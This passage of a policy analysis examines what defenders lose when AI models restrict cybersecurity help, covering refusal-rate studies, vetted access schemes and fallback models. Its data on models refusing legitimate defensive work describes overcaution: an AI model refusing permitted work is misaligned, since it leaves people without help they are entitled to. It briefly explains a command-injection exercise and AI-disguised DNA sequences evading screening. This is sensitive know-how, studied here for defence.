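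The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students indicated that they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that people who try to trick models often make false claims of authorisation, so the models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse. The refusal rate reached 50% when a request contained both an offensive word and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

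The true refusal rates are probably lower. The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. When they checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the search had counted 50%. The figure for malware analysis may be especially inflated because one of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a model could have used in a helpful answer that correctly warned a student about a suspicious file.

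The results are weak evidence about the newest models. The researchers tested three models, all from 2024, and looked at single answers, while today's agents may read thousands of files in one task. Anthropic's current blocks also come largely from separate classifiers, which can be stricter or looser than a model's own training. The zero for log analysis shows how misleading the old figures can be. The students' questions about logs may have contained little real attack code, while Hugging Face's logs were full of it.

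The study also doesn't measure how much a refusal hindered a student, who might have lost ten seconds or an hour. Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result in the paper.

### Cisco's "safety penalty"

Talos, the threat research group at the technology company Cisco, argues that refusals now put defenders at a serious disadvantage. Most security teams cannot afford to run a leading model themselves, so they rent access to one. When the model refuses to unscramble malware or explain an exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Talos calls this lost time the safety penalty. Attackers avoid it by choosing models with few restrictions, which have become nearly as capable as the restricted ones. Talos concludes that defenders increasingly accept the restrictions without getting a better model in return.

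Talos is part of Cisco, which sells security products and stands to gain if customers worry about depending on AI providers. Talos also gives no refusal rates of its own and advises companies to measure theirs. It says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response at Hugging Face, its main example. That is plausible, but Hugging Face's announcement mentions no delay and emphasises how fast the analysis was.

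Parts of the argument also conflict. If unrestricted models are nearly as good as the leading ones, defenders lose much from a leading model's refusal only when they have no unrestricted model ready. Talos makes this point itself, noting that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and that it could switch at short notice, while most organisations could not.

Attackers who run their own models also need the expensive hardware that, according to Talos, most security teams cannot afford. But they can take their time preparing, while a defender has to respond as soon as an attack begins. A defender who spends a day setting up a model during an attack could lose the customer database in that time, whereas an attacker who does the same before an attack only starts a day later.

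Talos also writes that every refusal during a live incident "multiplies by zero" the benefit of an AI assistant. That would be true only if the rest of the investigation depended on the refused request. Suppose a team sends 200 requests during an attack, and each answer saves 20 minutes. If the model refuses 10% of them at random, the team loses under 7 of the 67 hours it would have saved. But if one of the refused requests asked the model to decode the attacker's commands, the other 180 answers may be little use, because the team still doesn't know what the attacker did. The refusal rate, which Talos wants companies to measure, would be 10% in both cases.

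In the earlier example, version B cost the invented software company $1,500 of its $30,000 worth of attack analysis. Hugging Face's experience suggests this estimate could be too low for a serious break-in. The loss would be $11,250 if the classifier blocked half the work instead of 20% and the company, with no model of its own, recovered a quarter of the blocked work instead of three quarters. Today's classifiers may already cause part of that loss, though Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer cyber requests than Fable 5 did in July.

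Version A would block the analysis and leave the company with a weaker model, which could help only if its own filter allowed the evidence. Under version C, the company could avoid most of the loss by getting approval before an attack. A small firm with no security staff would probably call in outside specialists instead, who would need their own approval for client work.

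## Teaching security to students and staff

Security training includes phishing lessons for office staff, secure coding lessons for developers, and attack practice for future specialists who will find flaws, write patches and investigate break-ins. Version B would barely affect the lessons for staff and developers. It would block AI help with much of the attack practice, but Fable 5.2 already blocks a large part of that.

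### Awareness training for office staff

Awareness training teaches ordinary employees to avoid common attacks, especially phishing, in which a message tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

Anthropic lists awareness training as benign, so version B would let a model write the lessons, but it might not let the model write practice phishing emails. A trainer would ask for a convincing message from the payroll department just as a thief would, and Anthropic prohibits help with phishing that delivers malware. A trainer who is blocked could still buy ready-made emails from training companies.

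Losing some of this help would also matter little if the training has little effect. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month randomised experiment with over 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Employees who clicked on a fake email saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, an error page. The lessons reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

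*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a 12-month study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, reports a more favourable result. Employees who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake, though careful people may again have been more likely to complete the training.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the lessons from differences between people, using 17 phishing tests of 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between employees. Clicking and seeing the lesson seemed to make a second click slightly more likely, but lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

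If the design of a lesson matters this much, AI could help by tailoring lessons cheaply. *TrainShield* (2026) describes a system that writes a lesson when someone does something risky, such as pasting a credit card number into a chatbot. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports a pilot in which 18 people's quiz accuracy rose by 20–25% after customised training, more than after a commercial course. But people who score better on a quiz may not catch more phishing in a busy inbox. Ho and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies also found higher quiz scores after training.

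### Secure coding for developers

Developers learn secure coding partly by studying flawed programs. Textbook examples can seem remote from their own work, so Frazier and Damevski (2026), in *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, used a model to insert flaws into students' own code. They randomly assigned 71 students at a US university to receive either their own altered code or a textbook example of the same type of flaw.

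In written comments, students said the flaws in their own code were clearer and more relevant. But the two groups' answers did not differ significantly on six survey questions about learning, such as how well they understood the flaw and whether they could fix it. The survey recorded only what students thought they had learned, and nobody tested whether they wrote safer code afterwards.

*Aware but Unprepared* (2025) proposes testing students' behavior by giving them a programming assistant secretly set up to suggest insecure code. The teacher watches whether students accept the suggestions, then sends each student a report explaining the flaws.

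Version B would allow most teaching of this kind, because Anthropic counts secure coding as benign. A classifier might still block a request to plant a flaw, since an attacker trying to sabotage an open-source project could make the same request. The teacher would lose little, because Frazier and Damevski needed only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

### Learning by attacking

Future specialists practise attacks on systems built for the purpose. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness, and players submit the flag to prove they have exploited it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traces these contests to the DEF CON hacker conference in the mid-1990s. In the "jeopardy" format, players solve separate challenges for points. In "attack-defense" contests, each team protects its own services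 while attacking the other teams' services. Universities and companies also use such challenges in ordinary courses. Larger exercises use a practice range, an isolated copy of a network on which trainees can attack or defend whole systems.

A typical beginner's challenge is a web page that checks whether another computer is reachable. The visitor types in an address, and the site inserts it into a command that runs on its own server. Because the site doesn't check the input, a student can add a semicolon and a second command after the address, and the server will run both commands. This is called command injection. The student solves the challenge by using the second command to print the file that contains the flag.

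The table shows what a model could do for this student. The entries are inferred from Anthropic's categories and current rules.

| Request | Fable 5.2 today | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain command injection | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Find the unsafe line in the page's source code | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write the input that prints the flag | Probably blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
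| Explain why an attempted attack failed | Probably blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked |
| Repair the page | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

Under version B, a student without vetted access would clearly lose only one thing they have today, which is AI help with finding the unsafe line. The lost benefit would therefore be small here, even though version B blocks the core of the exercise. Version A would also take away help with the explanation and the repair.

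### What happens when students have an AI tutor

Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*. They built an AI tutor into a 15-week security course at a US university in spring 2025 and analysed 142,526 questions from 309 students. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, with instructions to guide students rather than give them answers.

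Students mostly wanted help with the exercise they were working on. In about 35% of their messages, they asked the tutor to check or fix something, and in another 17% they asked how to carry out a step. They asked about a concept or the details of a challenge in only 8% of messages, and for the whole solution in 3.5%.

However, much of the course was ordinary computing. About 59% of the conversations were in four modules on the Linux command line, data formats and permissions, web and database basics, and computer architecture. Version B would allow most of these. The other 41% covered web attacks, network security, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and memory flaws, so version B would disrupt at most roughly 41% of the conversations.

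In those modules, a classifier could block even a question about what an error message meant. By default, the tutor attached the student's latest saved file and recent commands to every message, so the classifier would also receive attack code, as it did with Hugging Face's logs.

The study had no comparison group without the tutor, so it does not show how much the tutor helped. Students finished 94.6% of the challenges on which they had only a short exchange with the tutor. In longer conversations, they finished 90.7% when they asked focused questions and 87.5% when they mainly pasted in their work and waited for a diagnosis. That last difference may only reflect that better students ask better questions. Tompkins and colleagues point out that finishing a challenge does not necessarily mean learning from it.

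About 56% of the 293 students in the survey analysis agreed that the tutor helped them understand concepts. But 57% stopped using it or used it less during the course, most often because it was bad at harder challenges. One student switched to o3, a stronger OpenAI model, because the tutor didn't seem to do enough reasoning. Today's fallback models are far better than GPT-4o, so a student who had to use one would probably get more help than these students did, if the fallback's own filter allowed the question.

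Evidence from contests is more limited. Xi and colleagues studied a 2025 contest, held across three regions, in which teams used language models. Teams that let an AI agent do some or all of the work on its own completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing. This result measures how well people and models solve challenges together, but it is little evidence of what the people could do alone afterwards.

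*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a newcomer who had to write attack code using only printable characters. An AI assistant named the type of problem and suggested a suitable encoding technique, but did not produce the flag. Without that hint, the player would probably have given up. Version B and today's rules on Fable 5.2 would probably both block it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one beginner who used an AI agent with 29 people who had entered an earlier contest. One person's experience can show that such learning is possible, but not how common it is.

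### When more help means less learning

A student who gets the answer from a model may learn less than one who struggles with the problem. Tompkins and colleagues cite a large experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on later exams taken without AI than students who never had it. So blocking a request for the full solution might even help a student in a security course.

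How the tutor is set up also seems to matter. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared three groups in an undergraduate statistics course: students with guided AI help, with unrestricted AI, and with no AI. During practice, the guided students did no better than the others. On a later quiz taken without AI, they scored 23 points higher than those who had practiced without it and 16 points higher than those who had practiced with unrestricted AI. The second difference could be due to chance, and the paper calls the whole pattern exploratory. No comparable experiment in a security course has measured what students can do on their own after learning with a current model.

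### The shortage of security workers

Supporters of using AI to teach security often point to a shortage of security workers. The best-known figure comes from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. Its *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) estimated that 5.5 million people worked in the field worldwide and that employers needed 4.8 million more.

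ISC2 calculated the second number by asking people in the field how many staff their organisations needed to be properly secure, then subtracting the number already working. The result therefore measures how many more staff respondents think their employers need, which can far exceed the number of jobs on offer. ISC2 dropped the estimate the following year, explaining in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) that respondents now considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff. A third of organisations also lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately, and more graduates would not solve that.

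However, CyberSN, a recruitment firm, counted 235,786 US security job postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025 (*Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September*, 2026). Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, reported an especially large drop in leadership posts, and Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, used the same data to question whether the shortage exists. CyberSN stresses that it counts postings, not people, so its figures may leave out employers that need staff but do not advertise.

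Beginners seem to have the hardest time finding security work. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports an industry group's finding that senior security roles in the G7 countries had grown by 65% and junior roles by only 5.9%. The G7 includes the US, so this growth is hard to reconcile with the drop CyberSN reported. The two sources probably count jobs differently.

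If employers hire few beginners, training one more adds little to defence in the short run. But practice outside work may become more important. The SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, warns that AI is automating the entry-level work that newcomers used to learn from.

### Many learners, small losses

The total loss could be large because students far outnumber the specialists who can get vetted access, and few students have an employer or systems of their own to name in an application. For example, if 200,000 learners each lost five hours a year to blocked questions, together they would lose a million hours a year, or about 500 years of full-time work.

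However, most of those hours would matter less than an hour lost during an attack. A student who cannot get an answer today can ask a teacher tomorrow, and an exercise like the command injection challenge already comes with lectures and published solutions to similar problems. Older models could also teach the material. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) found that the models of the time had a strong grasp of the technical knowledge behind these contests. They often failed to solve the challenges, partly because they lacked the right tools, but a tutor can explain the techniques without being able to solve the challenges.

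Version A would therefore interrupt beginners often, but they would probably lose little in the long run as long as a weaker model still answered their questions. If every company also applied the rule to its older models, beginners would have to rely on books, teachers and open-weight models.

Advanced learners would lose more. They ask about recent techniques that few textbooks cover, and GPT-4o's failures on the harder modules suggest that an older model may not be able to help them. Companies that use vetted access to train penetration testers would lose AI help under version B but could keep it under version C. A talented student practising alone would probably get no help under either version.

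## What defenders use instead when a model is blocked

When the strongest public model refuses a request, a defender can use a weaker hosted model, run an open-weight model, apply for vetted access or do the work by hand. The table gives rough estimates of how much of the lost help each option recovers. Version B of the rule would remove vetted access.

| Substitute | Share of the blocked value it recovers | Who can use it | Cost and delay |
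|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker hosted model | Most of it for simple flaws, about a fifth to a half for exploits | Anyone, if that model's own filter allows the request | Cheap and immediate |
| Open-weight model | Most of it for simple flaws, uncertain for hard ones | Teams with hardware and someone to run it | Hours or days to set up |
| Vetted access | Nearly all at the right level, little at the wrong one | People and organisations that pass the checks | Days to weeks |
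| Human labour | Part of it for valuable jobs, none for many small ones | Organisations that can find and pay specialists | Expensive and slow |

### Falling back to a weaker model

A weaker model can search for flaws almost as well as a stronger one, at least when the flaws are not too hard to find. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 caused crashes in open-source software about as often as Mythos 5.1 did. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar result, in which the general model GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks the specialised model lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

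The gap is much wider for exploits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest model for vetted defenders. The model developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. Refusals could explain some of that gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol declines many such requests even when OpenAI switches off the filters around it.

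On the hardest jobs, a weaker model may not help defenders at all. Jared Atkinson, the technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to do tasks that earlier models had failed at despite repeated attempts over several weeks. OpenAI chose that comment for its announcement, so it probably describes an unusually good result.

A few hard jobs can account for most of the value of defensive work. Suppose a company's code contains nine simple flaws that would each cause $1,000 of damage and one difficult flaw that would cause $50,000. A weaker model that finds only the simple ones catches 90% of the flaws, but they account for only about 15% of the potential damage.

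### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested how defenders manage without the strongest models. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

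The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress wrote that they understood the Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company directly that it needs an export licence. They asked the department whether other public models had the same capability.

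On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Defenders still had other models. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so Glasswing partners presumably kept access to Mythos Preview. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI had also released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders during the suspension.

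Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Defenders could therefore have used other models to get the same results for this work. But Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had a reason to emphasise how ordinary the findings were. It also described the flaws as minor, simple and already known, so the test is a poor guide to how well other models would handle harder ones.

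Anthropic's account of the suspension does not measure any harm to defenders. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that the suspension weakened defences, but gave no figure. Any harm would have been hard to detect. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few teams could have come to depend on it, and its safeguards already blocked most dual-use security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but only a small group could use it.

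For most of those users, the suspension probably meant delay. Suppose a team found a serious flaw on 1 July that it would otherwise have found on 12 June. RAND's secret flaws became public at a rate of 5.76% a year. If attackers find flaws at that rate, they would have about a 0.3% chance of finding this one during the 19-day delay, or about three in every 1,000 such flaws. Today's scanners have probably raised that rate. A permanent rule would also do more harm than a short suspension, because some flaws would stay in the software for years.

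### If other models do just as well

Two days after the order, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift it. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media counted them, at least 26 of them from current or former security chiefs. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported the group's view that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

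The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They wrote that Amazon's technique had unlocked only secure code review, and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi had similar capabilities. They also argued that programmers and security teams need AI to fix flaws before adversaries find them.

Zack Korman, a cofounder of the security startup Embroidery, replied that the letter's statements contradicted each other, and they are in tension. If other models do as well as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, defenders lose little when those two go offline, but the order also does little to stop attackers, who can use the same alternatives. If the two models are much better, defenders lose a lot, but the order may also keep a powerful tool from attackers. Korman also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos even before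 the order.

The signatories' two claims could each be true of different tasks. Many models can review code for simple flaws, so restricting one of them makes little difference to defenders or attackers. Far fewer can turn a difficult flaw into a working exploit, so restricting one of those hinders both groups more.

Even so, attackers and defenders may not recover equal shares of what they lose. A criminal who will break into any company that runs an outdated version of Linux needs only one working exploit, and would have GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 to choose from. A defender who wants to test all 948 flaws would lose 782 of the tests. An attacker with one particular target is worse off than the criminal who will accept any target, because the weaker model may fail on every flaw in that target's systems. Employers also limit which models defenders can use on company code, and criminals can ignore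 such limits.

### Running an open-weight model

Once a team has downloaded an open-weight model, no company or government can switch it off remotely. A team with its own copy of Kimi K2.7 could have kept working on 12 June. It could also have examined malware and stolen passwords without sending them to an outside company, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

An open-weight model could recover most of the value lost when hosted models refuse tasks they could easily do, such as explaining a piece of malware. It is less clear how much it would recover on hard tasks. The open letter's signatories wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, but a few months can matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in July, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, and produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits as the newer model. Part of that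 difference comes from GPT-6 Cyber's special training, so the gap between two general models would probably be smaller.

Open-weight models sometimes refuse too. Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of the student defenders' requests in the study by Campbell and colleagues. A skilled team can retrain a model to refuse less, but a small company may not have anyone who knows how.

The main drawbacks of running an open-weight model locally are the hardware, which Talos says most security teams can't afford, and the preparation. Teams can rent a hosted open-weight model instead, but then the evidence leaves their machines and the host's rules apply. A team also has to test its model before an attack, or it may find that the model can't do the job.

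### How OpenAI's vetted access has grown

Vetted access can recover more of what defenders lose than the other substitutes can, because it loosens the safeguards on the strong models themselves. OpenAI started a pilot in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions had created friction for people working in good faith. Individuals could prove their identity to get fewer refusals, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation.

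In April, OpenAI began extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer requests and can examine compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI named US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the early participants.

In August, OpenAI divided the scheme, by then part of a programme called Daybreak, into two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from general models for everyday defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for tasks such as exploit development. OpenAI compared the two levels on a set of advanced requests, for example to chain several exploits together or bypass a login:

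| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access gets defenders almost no additional answers to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training makes it refuse even when the filters are off. With Red access, defenders get an answer to nearly every request. The test measures only how often a model responds, so some of the answers may not have worked. It also leaves out the everyday work that Blue is meant for.

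OpenAI has since tightened access to its newest models. In August, it said that approved individuals could get either level, but it now says on a help page that individuals cannot apply for Red. Blue still loosens the safeguards on the slightly older GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of customers would get it at first.

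OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains how a company can get looser safeguards. The company fills in a form and proves its identity through an outside verification service. OpenAI then decides whether the company is eligible, but the guide gives no target time for that decision. After approval, an administrator still has to switch on the looser safeguards for particular users or projects, and the change takes effect in about 10 to 15 minutes.

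### Anthropic's three levels

By December, Anthropic had published more detailed conditions for its Cyber Verification Program:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
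| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The two-day target is an improvement on Anthropic's October target of answering every application within seven business days. If the two-day target had been in place in July, Hugging Face could have applied on the day it cut off the attack and expected an answer before it announced the attack three days later. But even a two-day wait can be too long during an attack.

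For Defense Access, individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide a registration number and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December, they will need a form that resists phishing. For Red Team Access, they must also have background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

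Members also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps their data to look for misuse, as it does in its programme for biologists, unless their organisation already has an exemption. OpenAI handles requests for zero data retention separately from vetted access. A hospital whose incident logs contain patient records might be unable to accept these terms even if it passes every identity check.

### Who is left out

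Vetted access has reached only a small part of the profession. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces had it. Even 10,000 users would be about 0.2% of the 5.5 million security workers that ISC2 estimated in 2024, although many of the others never need to write an exploit. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

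Andrew O'Shei, who teaches app development in Paris, argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026) that restricting the model gives large companies a head start while the volunteers who write their open-source components wait. He says those volunteers also have their code searched by automated discovery tools. Volunteers can still get some access, because both OpenAI and Anthropic accept individuals at their lower level. Anthropic's lower level covers confirming vulnerabilities, which is much of what a maintainer needs to test a patch. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, and named open-source maintainers among the priorities. But volunteers still have to apply and show identification, which those who contribute under a pseudonym may not want to do.

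Eligibility rules can also exclude small testing firms. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and provide evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. Even a skilled freelancer cannot meet these conditions, and OpenAI's Red level is also closed to individuals.

Researchers outside the United States have less certain access. In October, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access, none of which a researcher can change by writing a better application. OpenAI's subsidies also started in the US, with partner countries to follow. The June order was an extreme case. It excluded people by nationality regardless of their work, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

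Some excluded defenders can get help indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how OpenAI supplies its models to security companies, which build them into products and services. By September, there were more than 35 of these. Defenders can also hire firms that Anthropic has approved for client work. The online shop could therefore hire a vetted company without applying for access itself, but it would have to pay the company and could not ask the model follow-up questions.

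### Doing the work by hand

Given enough time, human specialists can do much of what a blocked model would have done, but few are qualified for the hardest jobs. Anthropic says only the most skilled security experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Cost determines which jobs people take over from a blocked model. If a company needed an exploit to test a patch, a specialist working 40 hours at $150 an hour would cost $6,000. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists the model's price at $20 per million tokens of input and $100 per million tokens of output. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word. A run with 50 million tokens of input and 2 million of output would cost $1,200.

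If the test is worth $10,000 to the company, using the model would leave it $8,800 better off and hiring the specialist would leave it $4,000 better off, so the specialist recovers about 45% of the benefit lost when the model is blocked. If the test is worth only $5,000, the company would pay for the model but not for the specialist, so it would lose the whole benefit. A bank would therefore probably still test its payment system by hand, while a small firm would skip many of its tests.

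The delay also makes the work less useful. A week of extra testing before a planned release may do little harm, but a week's delay during a break-in gives the attacker time to do more damage. Volunteer maintainers often have no money for specialists, and some, like curl's, have almost no spare time either.

### Defence behind closed doors

AI companies can also look for weaknesses themselves and tell outsiders only what to do about them. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms, and are withholding their methods.

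They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Defenders can act on this warning without knowing the details, because they can avoid the weakness by switching to the new standards. For an ordinary software flaw, a warning without details would be nearly useless. The maintainer of the image library could not repair her old decoder if someone told her only that the library had a problem somewhere.

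But secrecy also makes the response less efficient, because companies don't know which of their systems use the affected algorithms and so can't move those first. Outside cryptographers can't check the findings or look for related weaknesses. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details carried little risk.

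The two companies are also strengthening safeguards on their commercial models to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the new safeguards also block outside cryptographers, more of that research will depend on the AI companies' own staff and the outsiders they choose to give access.

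Closed research suits cryptography because a few algorithms protect almost everyone, so one team's discovery can benefit the whole internet. It suits most other software less well. Anthropic cannot search the online shop's private code without the shop's permission, and finding the missing ownership check would protect only that shop's customers.

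## Whether biology has a comparable defensive demand

AI companies accept that their biology rules block a lot of legitimate work. If people who protect others from disease lose as much under those rules as security teams would lose under version B, then lost defensive work is no special reason to treat cybersecurity differently. Whether they do depends on what counts as defence in biology. Guarding against outbreaks and biological attacks is a fairly small field, and much of the work doesn't require dangerous help from AI. Medicine as a whole is far larger, and strict rules there could do more harm than they would in cybersecurity.

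### Biodefence and the rest of biology

Biodefence means protecting people from outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. It includes developing vaccines and diagnostic tests, watching for outbreaks, and screening orders for custom-made DNA. Manufacturers check the sequence a laboratory orders to avoid shipping part of a dangerous pathogen to the wrong customer. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also lists better masks, cleaner indoor air and models of how a disease spreads.

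Most biology has aims other than defense. A scientist looking for a cancer drug has no attacker to defend against and no outbreak to stop. The boundary is blurred, because the same laboratory may use the same methods to develop cancer drugs and vaccines. But a strict rule would mostly block defensive work in cybersecurity, and medical or basic research in biology. People with a legitimate reason to write an exploit usually want to defend something, whereas legitimate protein design is usually meant to treat a disease or help explain how cells work.

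The argument that cybersecurity has the greater defensive demand makes four claims about its defenders:

- They need the same outputs as attackers.
- They are numerous and spread across many organisations.
- They need help every day.
- They can copy a fix at once and at almost no cost.

Biodefence shares some of these features, and the last one least of all.

### Needing what an attacker needs

A maintainer who tests a patch needs the same malicious file as an attacker. Some defenders in biology also need dangerous help. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and advice on growing it could also help somebody planning an attack. The overlap is smaller than this suggests, though, because live vaccines contain weakened strains, and many newer vaccines contain only a piece of the pathogen or the genetic instructions for making that piece.

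Software for designing vaccines can be dual-use too. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of tools that predict how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine developers can use the predictions to prepare, but an attacker could use them to design a more harmful variant. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange considers protein design to favour neither attack nor defence, since making a protein that blocks a disease is about as easy as making one that worsens it.

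DNA screening has its own version of a penetration test. In a study published in *Science*, researchers examined whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences well enough to get past screening. Manufacturers need to know about gaps in screening, but an attacker could use the study's data to find them. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS therefore release the data and tools in tiers, with stricter conditions for the riskier material.

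Other biodefence work gives attackers almost nothing. Moulange's example is microbial forensics, the work of determining whether somebody engineered a pathogen and which laboratory it came from. Attackers who expect investigators to trace a pathogen to them may decide not to release it. A health office that tracks hospital admissions or compares types of mask doesn't need dangerous information either.

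Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, have proposed where to draw the line. They wrote 542 questions for testing AI models and sorted them into three sets:

| Set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity experts |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
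| Harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

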